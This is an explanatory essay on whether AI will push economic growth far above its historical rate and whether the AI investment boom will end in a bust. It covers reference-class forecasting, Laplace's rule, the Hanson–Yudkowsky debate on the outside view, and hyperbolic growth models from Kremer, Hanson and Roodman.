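# Does AI break the historical patterns of economic growth and of boom and bust?

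## The two claims and the terms they use

Economists, investors and AI researchers often forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by looking at earlier technologies and investment booms. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Investors have repeatedly put large sums into new technologies such as railways and the internet, bid up the price of the companies involved, and then lost much of their money. People who expect AI to depart from this record make two claims, and either could be true while the other is false.

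The growth claim is that AI will raise economic growth far above its historical rate. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined a strong version of it. They call growth explosive when the world's inflation-adjusted output in a year is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from disasters. Growth at 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, would double world output in under three years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), used a slightly lower bar. They debated whether the growth rate would rise tenfold for at least ten years if AI could do most or all human work. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy, an economist, at 10% to 20%.

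Milder versions are also common. Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth the next year, from 2% to 4%, according to Kalinga TV's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. The US economy grew at least that fast in several years of the late 1990s, so one year of 4% growth would not break the historical pattern, though several decades of it would.

The no-bust claim is that the AI boom will not end as earlier booms did, in a crash that wipes out much of the rise in share prices and halts much of the investment. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a version of it when he said "this time is different", but he ruled out a bust only "for a while", according to Axios' *Nvidia's Huang says no chip bust "for a while"*. Onwurah opposes the claim in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, disputing the idea that transformative technologies change the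 rules of finance. She is a British member of parliament who once worked for a telecoms company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom.

### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Income per person is roughly GDP divided by population. It is a better guide to living standards than GDP, which can rise just because the population grows.

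Total factor productivity is output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Two factories with the same staff and the same machines may turn out different quantities because one has better methods, and productivity in this sense is the name for the difference. One of the equations that Erdil and Besiroglu use makes the idea exact:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A stands for everything else that affects output. If labour grows by 1% and capital by 2%, output should grow by about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3%. If output grows by 2.3%, the extra percentage point is growth in total factor productivity.

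### A higher level or a faster rate

A new technology can raise an economy's output once or raise its growth rate permanently. An economy that starts with an output of 100 and grows by 2% a year has an output of 181 after 30 years. If a technology raises output by 10% once and growth stays at 2%, output reaches 199. If the technology instead raises growth to 3% for the whole period, output reaches 243, which is 34% above the original path, and the gap is still widening.

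A one-time gain and a lasting acceleration look alike for a long time. The economy growing at 3% needs about ten years to catch up with the one that gained 10% at the start. If the 10% gain instead arrives gradually over a decade, as firms take up the technology, measured growth in those years is also very close to 3%. A statistician looking only at that decade could not tell the two apart.

Published forecasts for AI mix GDP levels with growth rates. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the US economy up to 2030 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and about 32% higher in the extreme one. These three figures all describe the level of GDP at one date. The extreme scenario also has a growth rate,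 which reaches 15% a year. That is half the threshold for explosive growth, and it applies to only one country. The model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robots, so it can't be used to tell whether such growth would last. If growth then fell back to 2%, Americans would keep a one-time gain of about a third.

These scenarios have no probabilities attached. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the largest figure, a US economy of $44 trillion in 2030, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* pointed out that the number was not a prediction.

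The distinction matters less if the surge is large enough. Growth of 20% a year for ten years multiplies output by six, which Clancy compares to about 90 years of progress at the usual 2%. An economy that grew that fast for a decade and then slowed down would still have broken its historical growth pattern.

### A crash, a recession and a financial crisis

People use "bust" loosely for three different events. The mildest is a fall in share prices. Financial reporters call a fall of 20% from a recent high a bear market, as in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on a technology-heavy US exchange, briefly reached that threshold on 25 November 2026, seven weeks after its record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that an index of chip makers had by then lost more than 43% since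 June. By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100 was about 17% below its record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). By most standards, chip shares have crashed. Whether the AI boom as a whole has crashed depends on whether prices recover and on the threshold used, which differs between studies of bubbles.

In a recession, output and employment fall across most of the economy for months. A common rule of thumb is two successive quarters of falling GDP, though in the United States a committee of economists uses several measures to date recessions. In a financial crisis, many lenders fail or nearly fail, and credit becomes hard to get even for businesses that had nothing to do with the boom.

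These events need not happen together. US share prices fell by about a fifth on a single day in October 1987, but the next recession did not begin until 1990. The dot-com crash was accompanied by a recession in 2001 but not by a banking crisis. In 2008 the country had a crash, a recession and a banking crisis at once. Onwurah thinks the debts behind the AI boom look more like those before 2008 than those of 2001.

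Economists who take an AI crash seriously disagree about whether it would cause a recession. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), expects that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on the economy, said, also in 2026, that stock-market busts alone have rarely caused one, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The consultancy Capital Economics thought that a retreat in AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession as long as demand for AI services stayed firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

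A recession would not refute the growth claim either. American growth has averaged 2% a year over a long period that includes the Great Depression and more than a dozen smaller slumps. An economy with much faster average growth could also shrink for a year.

### Four combinations

Growth may or may not depart from its historical pattern, and the boom may or may not end in a bust, so there are four possible outcomes.

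| | The boom ends in a bust | The boom does not end in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth rises far above its historical rate** | AI transforms the economy, but many of the people who paid for the early data centres and AI companies lose their money. | Output accelerates, and AI companies earn enough, soon enough, to justify what investors paid. |
| **Growth stays near its historical rate** | AI proves useful on an ordinary scale, or spreads slowly, and investors who paid for more take the loss. | AI adds about as much as earlier technologies did, and share prices and spending level off without collapsing. |

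Several prominent people hold views close to the one in the top left box. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) noted that the chief executive of OpenAI has warned that investors are "overexcited about AI" and that the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has acknowledged some irrationality in the sector. Both still expect AI to be transformative. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein similarly said that AI is "probably a bubble" but also a significant, perhaps transformational, aid to productivity. "Transformational" doesn't specify a growth rate, and lasting growth of 3% instead of 2% might well qualify.

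The combination is possible because a technology can enrich its users without enriching its sellers. Furman argued that AI may do this because customers can easily switch between companies' models, and an older model is good enough for most purposes. Competition may therefore pass the gains on to users.

Forecasters can expect substantial advances in AI and still expect ordinary growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a strong record of accuracy. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%. These forecasts belong in the bottom row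 of the table, but could fit either column because they don't predict share prices.

Much of the public argument treats these questions as one. According to Khaleej Times, Adrian Cox, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, complained that talk of a single AI bubble is misleading because there are at least three possible bubbles, in valuations, in investment and in the technology itself. Someone who says "bubble" to mean that shares are overpriced can easily seem to be saying that AI does not work. Others then respond by listing things AI can do, which does not address whether shares are overpriced.

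The two camps also study different quantities over different periods. Explosive growth concerns world output at some point this century. Bernstein's case for a bubble concerns what a few companies must earn by about 2030. He put the industry's revenue so far at a little under $300 billion and the revenue needed to justify its planned spending at $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Growth models usually leave out such a shortfall. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios for 2030, acknowledges that the model omits business cycles and financial market disruptions, so an economist could accept every number in it and still expect a crash next year.

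Furman pointed to a connection between the two claims. Even a small chance that one AI company comes to dominate the world economy may justify a very high share price today. Bernstein could then be right in 80% or 90% of possible futures, and the investment could still be worth making on average. On this reasoning, a crash would not prove that investors had been foolish, though their losses would be just as large.

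### The outside view and the inside view

People who forecast AI's effects from past technologies or past booms use a method that psychologists first developed for much smaller problems. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students expected to need 33.9 more days on average, but those who finished during the study took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

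The students had reasoned from their plans, considering the chapters left to write and the days available. They were taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the workings of the case itself. They could instead have taken the outside view by asking how long such theses usually take. The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate.

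The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the distinction to a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making, and its members guessed that they would need about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. A few minutes earlier, the expert's own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman writes that the book took another eight years, and that the close match with the other groups' times was surely a fluke and no evidence for the method.

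In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the error the planning fallacy and explained it. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and planners who think through the steps one by one tend to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting with the average for the reference class and adjusting it only as far as one's knowledge of the particular case has proved reliable.

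Some evidence suggests that the remedy works. In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, people who had to connect their past experience with the task at hand lost their optimistic bias. But observers who forecast other people's finishing times relied more on the past and guessed too late. Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with few or no useful precedents, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000.

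On busts, the outside view starts from how often earlier booms ended in crashes, while the inside view starts from chip orders, revenues and debts. On growth, the inside view uses models of what happens when machines can replace workers, while the outside view uses the historical record, which can support either side. Clancy argues for scepticism from a century of steady growth through one major invention after another. Besiroglu appeals to a longer period, in which growth sped up after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution.

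## How a reference class is chosen, and why choices conflict

Clancy and Besiroglu could both appeal to history because AI belongs to more than one set of past cases. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such sets the reference class problem. For example, an insurer may want to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes, runs marathons and repairs roofs for a living will die within ten years. Smokers, runners and roofers die at different rates, and the insurer can't tell from death records which rate applies to him.

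The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the insurer may have plenty of data on smokers and on roofers, and almost none on roofers who smoke and run marathons. The narrowest possible class contains only the man himself, and has no record until he dies or survives. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid this difficulty, and that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it.

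### Five classes for AI

AI can be grouped with software products such as spreadsheets, databases and search engines, none of which visibly changed a country's long-run growth rate. It can also be grouped with steam power, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Those technologies took decades to have their full effect. A third option is to group AI with power looms and tractors as a form of automation. Those machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work.

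AI could also count as a new kind of worker. In the production function given earlier, doubling labour while capital stays the same raises output by 62%, and doubling both doubles output. But no rich country has doubled its workforce in a few years, so for this class we can calculate an effect but have almost no historical record to check it against. Finally, AI could change the growth regime, as farming and industry did, but that class has only those two members in the last 10,000 years.

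A single paper may use more than one reference class. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) compares AI to the invention of writing, because AI works on knowledge, whereas steam engines worked on materials. It also lists AI as the third great economic transformation, after farming and industry, and describes it as a general-purpose technology for thinking. The comparison with writing may be illuminating, but it yields no base rate, because there are no growth statistics for Mesopotamia before and after writing was invented there.

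The claim that the AI boom will not end in a bust has the same problem. The boom is a steep rise in one industry's share prices, a huge construction programme, and an investment that companies pay for partly with profits and partly with debt. Past booms of these three types may have ended differently from one another.

### How the choice moves the answer

A simple formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on the class. If an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule puts its chance of happening in the next trial at:

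(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any trials, every underlying frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If an event's true chance per trial is p, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The probability of n such trials followed by one with the event averages 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(n + 2), the probability that an event that has not happened in n trials will happen in the next one.

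Income per person in the richest economies has grown fairly steadily for about fifteen decades. If none of those decades brought a lasting break in the growth rate, the chance of one in the next decade is (0 + 1)/(15 + 2), or about 6%. Over the last 10,000 years, or 1,000 decades, the world economy changed regime twice, with farming and industry. That gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.3%, about a twentieth of the first figure.

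Time can also be counted in doublings of output. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson. The number of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. After about 1730 the economy's doubling time fell from 58 years to 15. These figures imply about 17 doublings of output in 10,000 years, roughly half of them since 1730. Two changes in 17 doublings give a 3/19, or 16%, chance of another change during the next doubling, which is about 11% over the next decade. This is more than thirty times the earlier answer, which used the same events and period.

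| Record used | Changes of regime | Number of trials | Chance in the next decade | Chance in the next seven decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest economies, 150 years, by decade | 0 | 15 | 6% | 30% |
| World, 10,000 years, by decade | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |
| World, 10,000 years, by doubling of output | 2 | about 17 | about 11% | about 50% |
| World, 2 million years, by decade | 2 | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.01% |

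Each figure depends on assumptions. The 6% comes from a record that starts just after the Industrial Revolution had raised growth. Starting in the 1720s instead gives about thirty decades with one change, and the formula then gives 2/32, which is also about 6%, so the start date matters little in this case. The formula's starting assumption matters more. Because the original record contains no breaks, the answer depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand, and another standard starting assumption, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, halves it to 3%. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 4% would also count as a break, as would a permanent fall to 1%, so the chance of explosive growth must be lower than the chance of a break.

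The 0.3% figure is based on the assumption that a decade in 6000 BC was as likely to bring a new growth regime as the present one, although the world then had only a few million people and very few specialists of any kind. It also depends on a convenient start date, early enough to include the spread of farming. Starting the record two million years ago would reduce the chance to almost zero.

Counting in doublings assumes that growth itself brings about new regimes, perhaps because more people with more knowledge make more discoveries. This may well be true, but it is a theory about causes, so a forecaster who relies on it has taken an inside view. The output estimates for early periods are also rough guesses. The 11% also depends on the current doubling time, and falls to 7% if world output doubles every 23 years, as it does at 3% annual growth, rather than every 15 as Hanson has it.

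Choices of this kind drive much of the public argument about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less over technical facts than over how to read the history of technology, including which time frame to use and which path to extrapolate. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but world output grew by about 3% that year.

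### Hanson and Yudkowsky on when past cases can guide a forecast

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, have argued for years about whether the outside view can be applied to AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered Yudkowsky's claim that no past situation is similar enough. Yudkowsky wanted cases that are close to repeated draws from one source, like earlier attempts to write a school textbook. If the right class is not immediately obvious, a forecaster who searches for one will be swayed by the answer he already has in mind.

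Hanson thought this far too strict. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, and checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that this class was slanted, and asked why one shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view usually improves on the inside view, just as simple formulas often beat expert intuition. He also cited a warning from psychological research that people tend to treat their own important decisions as unique even when useful statistics exist.

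In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that calculation works when every part of a system is understood precisely, which is why engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone has launched one. He accepted that the outside view works better for familiar tasks such as writing a thesis. He thought both methods fail for something new, with new causes at work. In that case, he argued, a forecaster can only reason about the causes, and should draw loose conclusions, without numbers, where the arguments are heavily one-sided.

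Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Human engineers produced that trend. He was confident that progress would speed up if machines that think a million times faster did the engineering instead, though he would not say by how much. The old trend would then be a poor guide because what produced it would have changed.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson made his own forecast from past cases. He described history as a series of abrupt jumps in growth and thought another might follow. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he defended grouping the earlier jumps together, arguing that all comparisons keep some features and ignore others. For example, only a hammer's weight and bulk matter when judging how hard it is to carry, but its colour and texture matter when judging it as a wall decoration.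 For growth, he trusted the features that economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who groups brains, farming, industry and AI under one word has nearly assumed the conclusion, and needs a causal reason for the grouping.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". Someone on the discussion site LessWrong had classed forecasts of transformative AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had a supposed success rate of zero. Hanson classed AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that it is badly mistaken to expect things to go on roughly as before. Once the outcome is known, each of them could explain why his own class was the right one or why the others were wrong.

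In an earlier imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people who disagree about a mechanism can at least look for evidence about it, while people who start from different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to proceed. But he gave the last word to the other speaker, who replied that people who agree about a mechanism may all be wrong, and that one of two conflicting outside views could still be more accurate than the best inside view.

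Hanson denied ever trying to end the argument by appealing to an outside view. In 2008 he had estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. He also described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with forecasts relying to different degrees on simple, well-tested features.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the evidence for the outside view. The experiments that support it concern tasks such as writing a thesis or Christmas shopping, over weeks or months. They provide little evidence about forecasts of growth over decades that are based on two earlier changes of regime. A participant in the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* defended outside views of long-run growth but said their benefit was proven only for the immediate future. Yudkowsky's alternative has no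 established record either. He admitted in 2008 that he could not think of a historical case in which loose causal reasoning and extrapolation had conflicted, so nobody could say which was usually right.

His objection is also much stronger for growth than for busts. Growth regimes have changed very rarely, while stock markets in many countries have boomed dozens of times under broadly similar conditions. A base rate from those booms therefore rests on a fair number of cases, though it may still be wrong for AI.

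Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed dropping the term "outside view". He noticed people using it to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim was too strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive on both his lists, one of outside views and one of inside views.

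Kokotajlo complained that people trusted all these methods because of experiments that tested only one of them. He didn't object to the methods themselves, but wanted people to name the one they were using. Yudkowsky predicted that people would just start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. His rule of thumb was that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than those differ from one another. Others thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is nearly always more than one.

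Most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies count as analogies under Yudkowsky's rule. They may still be useful, but the success of reference classes in predicting thesis deadlines is no reason to trust these comparisons.

### How analogies misled decision-makers in Vietnam

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong has studied what happens when powerful people reason from one or two past cases. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) uses interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to examine the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Three comparisons mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain gave in to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway. In Korea, the United States fought from 1950 to keep the South from falling to the communist North. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the French lost a decisive battle in Vietnam.

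Khong argues that the comparisons shaped the officials' thinking, though sceptics might say that politicians decide first and pick a suitable precedent afterwards. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) explains that an analogy defines the kind of problem officials face, and so suggests how much is at stake, whether acting is right, what to do and how likely it is to succeed. President Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich." His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

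Khong attributes the error to striking similarities, which draw attention away from differences that matter more. People who use the Munich analogy also assume that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check.

Psychologists have also found that people tend to recall past cases that look like the present one on the surface, and consider only later whether the underlying structure matches. Investors in technology shares easily remember the dot-com boom, but it may not be the best match.

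Khong's detailed evidence comes from one war that ended badly, so it can't show how often analogies mislead. Some analysts also think Johnson was at least as worried that abandoning South Vietnam would ruin his presidency at home. Still, officials with the same information could draw on three precedents, and the French defeat in Vietnam pointed to a different decision than Munich did.

### Tests for a reference class

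Choosing a reference class takes judgment, but forecasters can make it harder to cheat. The simplest safeguard is to fix the class before looking up the answer. Kahneman asked his colleague about similar textbook teams before learning that many had given up. A forecaster of AI's effects could write down a rule, such as "every technology that most large firms adopted", and let someone else find the growth rates. Most people who argue about AI already know the growth record, so they can't fully do this. They can still state the rule and apply it to every case that fits, including those that weaken their argument.

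The rule must also include cases where nothing much happened. A list of technologies that transformed the economy can't show how often promising technologies do so, because it leaves out the disappointments. A list of booms can be skewed too, because people remember the ones that crashed. Hanson's proposal to check the record of "unlike anything before" predictions would have met this requirement by counting the failed predictions too.

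Past cases should share the cause that is supposed to produce the outcome. Yudkowsky illustrated this with hemlock, the poison that killed Socrates. One can predict that someone who drinks it will die because earlier drinkers died, or because one knows what it does to nerves and muscles. Knowing how it works also shows which other cases are relevant. Economic growth stayed near 2% a year through electricity and computers, while people still did the work that machines could not do. That record is a good guide if people remain necessary in the same way, but if AI can replace them in nearly all work, the record comes from an economy that worked differently. Deciding which case applies requires an inside view, a judgment about how AI will change work, as well as statistics.

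When several classes pass, a forecaster should report the results from all of them. In the example, the range from 0.3% to 11% is more informative than any single figure in it, because it shows that the answer depends mainly on how one counts. Averaging the two figures would give about 6%, but weighting them equally would also be a judgement, and a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that anyone had made it.

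Finally, the forecaster should count independent episodes. Fifteen decades of steady growth amount to fewer than fifteen tests, because a single technology such as electricity took several decades to spread, so neighbouring decades largely repeat the same test. Adding countries inflates the count further. Twenty rich countries over fifteen decades give 300 observations and lower Laplace's figure to 0.3%, although these countries all adopted much the same inventions at much the same time. If the real tests were three major technologies, say electricity, the combustion engine and computers, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or a 20% chance that the next one breaks the pattern. With so few cases, that figure mostly reflects the formula's starting assumption, and 150 years of steady growth are weaker evidence against a break than they first appear.

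## Two historical records of growth: steady and accelerating

The two records measure different things. The steady one is income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology, usually represented by the United States. Economists call this "frontier growth" because these countries can't get richer by copying others. The accelerating one is total world output, which also rises when population grows and when poorer countries catch up. Both records can be accurate, so the dispute is over which one to extend into the future.

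### A century and a half at 2%

US income per person has followed a 2% annual growth trend since about 1870, and the Great Depression is the only large departure from it, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Growth in England and Western Europe has been less regular. Starting the American record in 1820 lowers the average to 1.7%, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

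A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2%, income doubles every 35 years and grows about twentyfold in 150 years. At 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, output would double every 2.6 years and multiply by about 14 in a decade, compared with 1.2 at 2%.

US income per person has grown at a steady rate, but total output has not, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has risen no faster than before, so each further 2% increase in income has taken more research than the last.

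### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Roodman assembled estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, in dollars of 1990. His figures give these averages:

| Period | World output at the end (billions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | $78 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1500 | $274 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | $741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
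| 1820 to 1913 | $2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | $5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | $16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2019 | $73,640 | 3.4% | 21 years |

Until 1820, nearly all of this growth came from population, which rose from about 4 million to just over a billion. Income per person rose only from $400, the level Roodman assumes for bare subsistence, to $712. So for most of the period it covers, the long record mainly measures population rather than living standards.

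### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

A short equation can describe both patterns:

g = a × Y^b

Here g is the growth rate, Y is output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

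If b is 1 and the economy starts out growing at 1% a year, it grows at 2% once it has doubled in size and at 4% after another doubling. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century and output becomes infinite after 100 years. With a smaller b, the doubling times shrink more slowly. At 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, but the total time is still finite, as it is for any b above zero.

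The general result takes two steps. The equation says that output rises by a × Y^(1+b) a year, and it follows that the quantity Y^(−b) falls by the fixed amount a × b every year. It must reach zero, which means infinite output, after

T = 1 / (b × g₀)

years, where g₀ is the growth rate today.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), so the prediction failed long before that date.

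No economy can produce infinite output, so the equation has to stop holding at some point, but we can't tell from the equation where. Roodman mentions that it leaves out the time inventions take to spread, the limits on natural resources, and the way people change their behaviour when circumstances change. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output shoots upwards and then collapses. An economy that had followed the curve for millennia could leave it when growth reached 3%, when it reached 30%, or by shrinking.

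### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for the acceleration, Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two old ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that population expands until income falls back to subsistence, so better farming eventually leads to more people rather than richer people. Later economists argued that more people means more inventors. A population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone in it can benefit from all of them because using an idea does not use it up.

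In Kremer's simplest model, output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land is fixed. Because land is limited, α is below one, and each extra worker adds less than the last. If each person has the same chance r of inventing something, then

growth rate of technology = r × P

Population rises until income per person is back at subsistence, which makes it grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

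growth rate of population = r × P / (1 − α)

Kremer took one-third as a generous estimate of 1 − α. At that value, population grows three times as fast as technology. The growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so b equals 1.

Kremer's data roughly fit this. In 10,000 BCE there were about 4 million people and the population grew by 0.0045% a year, while in 1900 there were 1.6 billion and it grew by 0.83%. The population had become about 400 times as large and its growth about 180 times as fast. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on tracing one world total through time, but there are only a handful of such societies.

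To show how the loop accelerates, Roodman imagines an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Because all four inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36.

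Falling birth rates broke this loop because extra output raised living standards but no longer produced a matching number of new inventors. Davidson dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880, when families there began having fewer children as they grew richer. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. In Kremer's fuller model, income rises gradually if population adjusts slowly, and beyond a certain income people choose smaller families.

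That explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it settled at a constant rate. The economist Charles Jones, whose equation Kremer discusses, assumed that ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of technology = r × P / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is below one and the number of researchers is fixed, technological growth gradually slows toward zero. Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its rate is then n / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year.

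On this theory, steady 2% growth depends on a supply of new researchers that may run out. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research, and that share can't rise forever. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible, but he also considers explosive growth plausible if AI systems replace the missing people in the feedback loop. Roodman is less satisfied with the theory, because American population growth fell by three-quarters while income per person stayed on trend. He thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries is harder to explain than the acceleration before it, and may be temporary.

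### Hanson's separate growth modes

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up smoothly, and farming and industry are parts of one curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead treats them as distinct modes, each growing at its own constant rate. A faster mode starts out tiny and eventually overtakes the slower one. In Hanson's preferred version, the doubling times for hunting and farming are close to those Yudkowsky quoted, but the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years rather than every 15. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, but industry has been replacing farming gradually.

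This model missed the output estimates by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, though part of that advantage comes from having more adjustable parameters. Hanson also tried a variant that simply adds four growth modes together. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the variant predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

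Hanson then estimated that if another change of mode resembled the earlier ones, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The date of the change was much less certain. Some ways of counting put it in 1976 or 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and others put it between 2067 and 2120.

Two more decades of data are now available to check the model's preferred version, which placed the midpoint of the industrial takeover in 2020. The model's growth rate at that point is roughly 5.5% a year, about half the rate of pure industry, but the world economy was growing at about 3% just before the pandemic.

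### Roodman's random histories

Roodman returned to the hyperbolic equation and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could delay or hasten all later growth. He fitted the model to 35 dates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found a b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, reports that the same model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043.

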